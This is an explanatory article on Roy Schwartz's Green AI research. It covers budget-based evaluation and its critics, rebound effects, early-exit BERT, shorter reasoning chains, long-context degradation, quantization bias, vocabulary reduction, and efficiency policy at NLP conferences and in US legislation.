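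These curves sometimes cross. On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did better than a convolutional neural network for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network did better with larger budgets. Counting trials also favors the network, because it ignores training time. The network took 39 seconds to train, compared with 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a cheaper chip. In another experiment, the researchers compared three ways of supplying a classifier with word embeddings. Simple embeddings were best for budgets under two hours, richer ones from a language model called ELMo were best for budgets between six hours and a day, and a version that also retrained ELMo was best for budgets of around ten days.

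The method can also reveal effort that a paper does not report. Dodge, Schwartz and their co-authors estimated that a researcher choosing settings at random would need 55 trials and 18 days of GPU time to match the published score of a well-known question-answering model. They also checked 50 papers from a 2018 NLP conference against a list of details that experimenters should report, and none included them all. While 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched. By early 2021, four NLP conferences had used a reproducibility checklist that Dodge created.

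Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is too low on average because it allows the same score to be drawn twice. Without repeats, the three possible pairs in the example have best scores of 75, 80 and 80, which raises the estimate to 78.3. Tang and colleagues proved that this alternative is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the original estimate led on average to the wrong choice between two networks.

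Dodge, Schwartz and the other original authors defended their estimate in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). An estimate can be right on average and still vary widely from one set of trials to the next, so they compared the methods by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Their original estimate had the smallest error. They then simulated researchers limited to 15 to 30 trials for each of two real models, and the unbiased estimate led these researchers to pick the worse model more often than the original estimate did.

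However, they ran this last test only for the full number of trials, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed and the methods differ most. With 100 trials, the curves were nearly identical. The choice of estimate therefore matters mainly to researchers who run few trials, the people the method was meant to help.

### The argument and its critics

The case for Green AI has four premises:

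1. Accuracy rises slowly as computation grows, so each further gain costs more than the last.
2. The growing cost harms the environment and excludes researchers without large budgets.
3. Researchers work on what their field rewards, and AI research rewards accuracy much more than efficiency.
4. Operation counts and budget curves make it possible to compare efficiency fairly.

Schwartz and colleagues concluded that the field should judge research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. They described Green AI as an "option not an exclusive mandate" and wrote that Red AI had made valuable contributions. A researcher can therefore agree with them and still think someone should run the largest experiments.

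Critics of the first premise can point out that larger models kept bringing benefits. Half a point on an image benchmark is a poor guide to the value of language models, which gain new abilities as they grow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation. On their central estimate, ten times the computation adds about 0.39 points, over a third of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The first premise still holds, since each further gain of that size takes ten times as much computation as the one before. But the gain from each tenfold increase did not shrink, and whether the next one is worth the computation depends on what people can do with the model. Schwartz and colleagues had granted in 2019 that the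 investment "still pays off", at a falling rate.

The second premise looks weaker if one large training run can serve millions of people. Schwartz and colleagues accepted this point and praised the public release of trained models, which saves others from training their own. But sharing a finished model does not give outsiders the means to study how to train one, and inference uses more computation as more people use the model. Dodge recalled an estimate, which he thought came from the chip company Nvidia, that inference made up about 90% of cloud spending on machine learning.

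One of the podcast's hosts compared AI with high-energy physics, where researchers accept that they must go to CERN because nobody else has such an accelerator. Dodge replied that AI researchers can run cheap experiments to make their work easier to compare. A team that spends $1 million training a model could spend another $10,000 testing it at intermediate stages. Someone with a smaller budget could then try to beat one of the early results.

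The fourth premise has attracted the most technical criticism. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares three types of language model and finds that their ranking can reverse when the measure of cost changes. One of them, the Universal Transformer, applies the same layer repeatedly, so it has few parameters for the amount of computation it does. Another, the Switch Transformer, has many parameters but uses only some of them for each token. FPO reflects the computational cost of both models better than a parameter count does, but it can still be a poor guide to speed. One reason, given in *The Framework Tax* (2023), is that a total does not show how many of the operations a chip can carry out at the same time. The sensible response is to report several measures. In 2021 Dodge advised researchers to at least report something, since most papers gave no figure for efficiency at all.

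A different objection is that efficiency may do little for the environment. In *Efficiency is Not Enough*, Wright, Igel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that reducing computation does not necessarily reduce energy use or carbon emissions, that efficiency can have unexpected effects on emissions over a model's life, and that computing equipment has environmental impacts beyond the emissions from its electricity.

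Cheaper computation may also lead people to use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient engines had increased coal consumption, an effect now called a rebound. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) states that a direct rebound requires improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning demand that grows substantially as the price falls. The paper predicts that developers will put any savings into longer reasoning and wider use.

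*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites Google's report that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in a year. With that saving, total energy use falls unless people send more than 33 times as many prompts or switch to requests that use more energy. Google has also acknowledged that AI's growing demand for energy may make the company's emissions harder to reduce.

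There is still little evidence on rebound effects in AI. *Expert Assessment* (2025) ranks them among the best-supported ways AI may harm the environment, but a later review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), describes research on such system-wide effects as limited and mostly conceptual. In 2020 Schwartz and his co-authors predicted that Green AI would reduce the field's environmental footprint, and the rebound argument is a good reason to doubt that efficiency alone will do so. The argument does not weaken the case for wider access. If experiments become half as expensive and twice as many people run them, emissions stay the same but access widens, which addresses Dodge's concern.

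### How much progress comes from better algorithms

By late 2026 efficiency had become a major source of progress in AI. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the computation needed for a given level of capability was falling. They used families of models trained with the same method to estimate how much extra computation improves capability, then attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate was that the computation required fell about sixfold every year. The range was wide, from no improvement to 50-fold, because they had suitable data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama.

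Other methods produce very different estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year.

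The small scale of that experiment may explain part of the difference. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, some efficiency gains are available only to organisations that already have a lot of computing power. A method may then serve one of Green AI's two aims but not the other, saving energy at a large company while doing nothing for a student with one GPU.

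Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms but stressed that computation was still essential to AI research. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Anthropic used. They had little information because the leading laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

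On the same day, Kaplan (2026) published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI's chief scientist had released a similar curve the month before, in a proposal for deciding when laboratories should hold back more capable models. Both curves show loss over time, whereas Schwartz and his co-authors had asked for performance to be plotted against the computational budget, which would show outsiders how much computation each improvement required.

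## Cheaper language models and public policy since 2020

Since "Green AI", Schwartz has worked on several ways to reduce the computation language models need. Most of them target inference, which can require a lot of hardware. Microsoft, for example, reported that processing Bing searches with BERT took more than 2,000 GPUs running simultaneously.

### Stopping early on easy inputs

Some inputs need less work than others. "The movie was awesome" is easy to classify as praise. A reviewer who wonders whether a 12-year-old or an award-winning writer came up with the plot is harder to classify, because the sentence contains words of praise that may be sarcastic. An ordinary model puts both sentences through all its layers. Schwartz, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, modified BERT-large, which has 24 layers, so that it could stop early on easy inputs:

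1. They attached a small classifier to each of four layers: the first, fifth, thirteenth and last. Normally only the last layer has one. They trained the four classifiers together, on every example.
2. Each classifier gives every possible label a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. The highest probability is its confidence.
3. Because classifiers are often overconfident, the researchers calibrated them, so that answers given with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time.
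4. When a new input arrives, the model runs as far as the first classifier. If the confidence is above a chosen threshold, the model gives that answer and stops. Otherwise it continues to the next classifier, reusing the work already done.

The calibration in step 3 divides every score by a number T, called the temperature:

Confidence = highest value of exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a classifier scores "positive" at 4 and "negative" at 2. Its confidence in "positive" is 88% with T = 1 and 73% with T = 2. If the threshold is 80%, the model stops at T = 1 and continues at T = 2. "Positive" ranks first either way, so T affects only when the model stops. The researchers chose T using validation data.

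On a news-classification dataset, the modified model used 80% less time than the standard one and stayed within 0.5% of its accuracy. On long film reviews, it used 40% less time with an equally small loss of accuracy. Training took about as long as usual, and the extra classifiers increased the number of parameters by less than 0.005%. Users can change the threshold after training, so a single model can run at a range of speeds.

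The results were weaker on the other three datasets. On single sentences from film reviews, the model did not reach the standard model's accuracy. On SNLI and MultiNLI, it was slightly better than a shortened BERT with a medium time budget and worse with a low one. Training the classifiers together seems to have made each one less accurate than it would have been if trained alone. The researchers also timed the model on one input at a time, but companies often process inputs in batches, where early stopping is harder to use because different inputs stop at different layers.

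Schwartz and colleagues calculated how well a model would do with a perfect stopping rule, one that always chose the earliest classifier that gave the right answer. It would have been four to six times as fast as the standard model and 1.8% to 6.9% more accurate, since early classifiers are sometimes right when the last one is wrong. Confidence is therefore a fairly crude guide to when a model should stop.

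The first classifier's confidence also partly reflects annotation artifacts, which are accidental clues to the label. On SNLI, it had a correlation of 0.39 with the confidence of a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, but just 0.14 with human annotators' agreement on the label. Some of the "easy" examples were probably easy because they contained these clues. A model that stops early on such examples saves computation on the benchmark, but may save less, or make more mistakes, on text without the clues.

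Later researchers have kept working on the stopping rule. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) warns that overconfident early layers reduce accuracy unless the thresholds are well tuned. *LYNX* (2025) applies early stopping to models that reason in writing before they answer. It sets the threshold using separate calibration examples to keep the share of wrong early stops near a limit the user chooses. This guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the calibration examples.

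### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of "thinking" before they answer, and every token in it takes computation. Developers had found that models that think for longer tend to solve more problems. Schwartz was the last author of *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether the longer of two attempts at the same question is also better.

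They had four openly available models answer each question 20 times. The questions came from three mathematics competitions, with 30 problems each, and from GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. For each question, they compared the answer from the shortest chain with the answers from the longest chain and a randomly chosen one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the mathematics problems.

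| Model | Longest chain | Random chain | Shortest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 28.9 | 47.7 | 63.4 |
| R1-32B | 37.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| R1-670B | 58.9 | 78.2 | 83.3 |

The widely quoted 34.5% is the gap in percentage points between the shortest and longest chains for the first model. The advantage over a random chain is much smaller for the other three models, at 2 to 5 points, or two to five of the 90 problems.

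Hassid and his co-authors used the finding to design a method called short-m@k. The method runs k attempts at a question in parallel and stops the rest as soon as m of them finish thinking. It then returns the most common answer among those m attempts, breaking ties in favor of the answer with the shortest chain of thought.

Suppose k = 5 and m = 3, and the five attempts would turn out as follows if they all ran to the end:

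| Attempt | Full length in tokens | Tokens used by short-3@5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12 |
| B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15 |
| C | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12 |
| D | 9,000 | 6,000 | 15 (never reached) |
| E | 12,000 | 6,000 | 15 (never reached) |

The program stops everything when attempt C finishes, and 12 wins by two votes to one. By then the attempts have used 27,000 tokens. Ordinary majority voting would wait for all five attempts, use 36,000 tokens, take twice as long and answer 15. With m = 1, the program would stop after attempt A, having used 20,000 tokens.

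With LN-Super-49B, short-1@k reached 57% accuracy in mathematics using about 60% of the tokens that majority voting needed for the same accuracy, which is the source of the reported 40% saving. With the other three models, short-1@k beat majority voting on small budgets but fell behind it on larger ones. Short-3@k beat majority voting in mathematics at every budget tested and was up to 33% faster. Its lead was about 4 points for R1-670B at 100,000 tokens per question.

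### Do short chains cause correct answers?

Comparing attempts at the same question rules out the possibility that short chains are more often correct only because easy questions produce them. Harder questions did need more thinking, up to 2.9 times as many tokens as easy ones. But a short chain may still be a sign that the model started with a good approach, since a model that starts badly keeps switching approaches. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of direction. In mathematics, R1-32B's correct chains contained an average of 95 such words, compared with 352 in its incorrect chains. If a bad start causes both the length and the mistake, stopping the model sooner would not correct its answer.

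On the hardest third of the science questions, however, correct chains were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer in all four models.

Short-m@k can work whether or not shorter reasoning causes better answers, because it only chooses among chains and does not shorten the model's reasoning. A fine-tuning experiment came closer to testing for a causal effect. The researchers generated ten solutions to each of 1,000 problems and built three training sets, one from the shortest solutions, one from the longest and one from a random selection. They trained a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on each set. In mathematics, the copy trained on short solutions scored 57.9%, compared with 56.3% for random solutions and 56.0% for long ones, and it used 5.8% fewer thinking tokens than the copy trained on random solutions.

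This is modest evidence that learning from short solutions helps. Short solutions are also more likely to be correct, so the benefit may come from better examples rather than from length. The safest conclusion is that training on short chains saves some computation and does no harm.

### Longer inputs

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) varied input length directly to test whether models make mistakes on long documents because they fail to find the relevant passage, as people often assume. Peng led the study, and Schwartz was the eighth of its ten authors. The researchers took short problems that models usually solve and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the information and the question. They also had the models repeat the information word for word to check that they could still find it.

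Accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could repeat everything perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly repeated 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The researchers then removed the possible distractions one at a time:

- They replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces. Llama's score for adding up three numbers from a list still fell by 48 points.
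- They put the information directly before the question, with the blank spaces in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20%.
- They hid the irrelevant tokens from the model's attention, so that only the distance between the information and the question changed. Llama's score on a programming test fell from 57.3% to 7.3%.

The last result suggests that the models had trouble with positions in the text that were rare in training. However, the researchers tested repetition and problem-solving separately, which leaves a gap in the argument, because a model that can repeat a passage when asked may still fail to use all of it while working on a problem.

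The larger commercial models of the time were much more robust. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did no worse on the addition task, and Gemini did better on school mathematics with the blank spaces than without them. Du and colleagues tested only five models, and newer ones have since replaced them all, so their percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Their remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only that copy. With about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant text, this raised a small Mistral model's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-document test. The remedy works only if the model copies the right information, which is harder in real documents.

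The study may help explain why long reasoning chains go wrong, since a model has to process its own chain as it continues to write. But blank spaces and essays are very different from a model's own reasoning, so the connection is still a hypothesis.

### Compressed models and smaller vocabularies

Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, for instance with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Marcuzzi, Ning, Schwartz and colleagues tested whether quantization also changes a model's social biases. They compressed four models in seven ways and ran them on 13 benchmarks.

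With 8 bits, the models did almost as well on a test of general knowledge as they had before compression. With 3 bits, Llama's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 42.6%. Compression made the models' text less toxic but slightly increased stereotypes and unfair decisions. One test uses questions that the accompanying text does not answer and measures how often the model relies on a stereotype instead. One compression method raised Llama's bias score on this test from 3.8 to 5.7 with 8 bits, 7.0 with 4 bits and 13.0 with 3 bits. A different method that also used 4 bits for the parameters lowered it to 2.3, and the standard Qwen model's score barely changed.

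The 8-bit result matters most in practice. Few people would use a model that had lost a third of its accuracy, but the 8-bit version of Llama lost only about one point on the knowledge test, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the increase in bias. The measured effect also depends on the bias test. When Marcuzzi and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to stereotypical sentences, compression seemed to reduce bias slightly.

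A later study, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), supports the warning. Compressed models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased answer in multiple-choice tests, but they showed more bias in open-ended answers. Ferrara was less certain that stronger compression makes the bias worse, because that result depended on which judge scored the answers.

Schwartz's group has also tried to save computation by changing a model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and produce. The group's 2025 method, SpeLLM, predicts several characters of a word at once instead of choosing from one long list of tokens. It reduced running time by an average of 5.1% across four models.

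In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) built on the evidence that models represent "dogs" roughly as "dog" plus a plural. Most vocabularies have separate entries for "walk", "walked" and "walking". The new method stores "walk" once and adds a vector for the past tense or another form when needed. In tests on five languages, it freed 10% to 40% of the vocabulary with little effect on accuracy. Developers can give the freed entries to languages whose words the model would otherwise split into many pieces, so that text in those languages takes less computation to process.

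### Efficiency at NLP conferences

In 2021 the European NLP conference EACL introduced a track for research on efficiency, chaired by Schwartz and Emma Strubell. In *Green and Sustainable NLP*, they blamed rising costs and emissions, as "Green AI" had, on a community that mainly valued record scores. According to his CV, Schwartz was senior area chair for the equivalent tracks at the North American conference in 2021 and 2022. In 2022 he co-organised a week-long seminar on efficient NLP at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and helped run SustaiNLP, a workshop on simple and efficient methods.

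The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, appointed Schwartz to a committee on efficient NLP for 2021–2022. The committee looked for ways the association could reduce the amount of computation used in research, for the reasons given in "Green AI". ACL's *Efficient NLP policy document* also names Dodge, Strubell, Iryna Gurevych and Andreas Rücklé as contacts.

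Both efforts lasted. ACL now has an official policy on efficient NLP, and "Efficient Methods for NLP" is a subject area for papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system. This area gives papers on efficiency reviewers who know the topic, but it does not require researchers in other areas to report how much computing their experiments used.

### Carbon emissions and legislation

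*Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt et al., 2022), which Schwartz and Strubell co-wrote, estimates the emissions caused by computation. Its method multiplies the electricity a job uses by the marginal emissions rate, which is the emissions from generating one more unit of electricity at that place and time. Strubell's 2019 estimates had used a national average.

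For example, if the marginal rate is 0.6 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in the evening and 0.3 kg at midday, moving a 100-kilowatt-hour job from evening to midday cuts its emissions from 60 kg to 30 kg.

The researchers tested three ways to reduce emissions on Microsoft's Azure cloud: moving a job to another region, running it at another time of day, and pausing it whenever the marginal emissions rate rose above a limit. They found that the time of day made a meaningful difference to emissions. Dodge and colleagues argued that cloud companies should tell customers the emissions rates, since users can't take these steps without them.

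In February 2024, American legislators proposed wider disclosure through the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, led in the Senate by Edward Markey and Martin Heinrich. The bill would have created a voluntary system for AI developers and operators to report environmental impacts. According to *Wyden, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Investigate, Measure Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Senator Wyden's office, it would also have required the Environmental Protection Agency to study those impacts within two years and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to convene experts on measuring them.

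Markey and Representative Don Beyer reintroduced the bill on 9 June 2026. The new version would require AI data centres to report their energy use and environmental impacts, and would fine those that did not, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). It keeps the study and the group of experts. Mandatory reporting would close a gap in the 2024 version, which would have let the companies with the worst figures withhold them. However, a data centre's total does not show how much computation went into a particular model, so these reports alone would not allow the comparisons between models that Schwartz has called for.

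The Schwartz Lab says that it contributed to the Act but does not explain how. Its undated announcement credits the bill to Markey and Heinrich, so it probably refers to the 2024 version. Schwartz is not listed as a supporter of either version, but both lists include only organisations, so his absence does not count against the lab's claim.

No interview in English or Hebrew has come to light in which Schwartz discusses catastrophic risks from AI or the regulation of AI safety.
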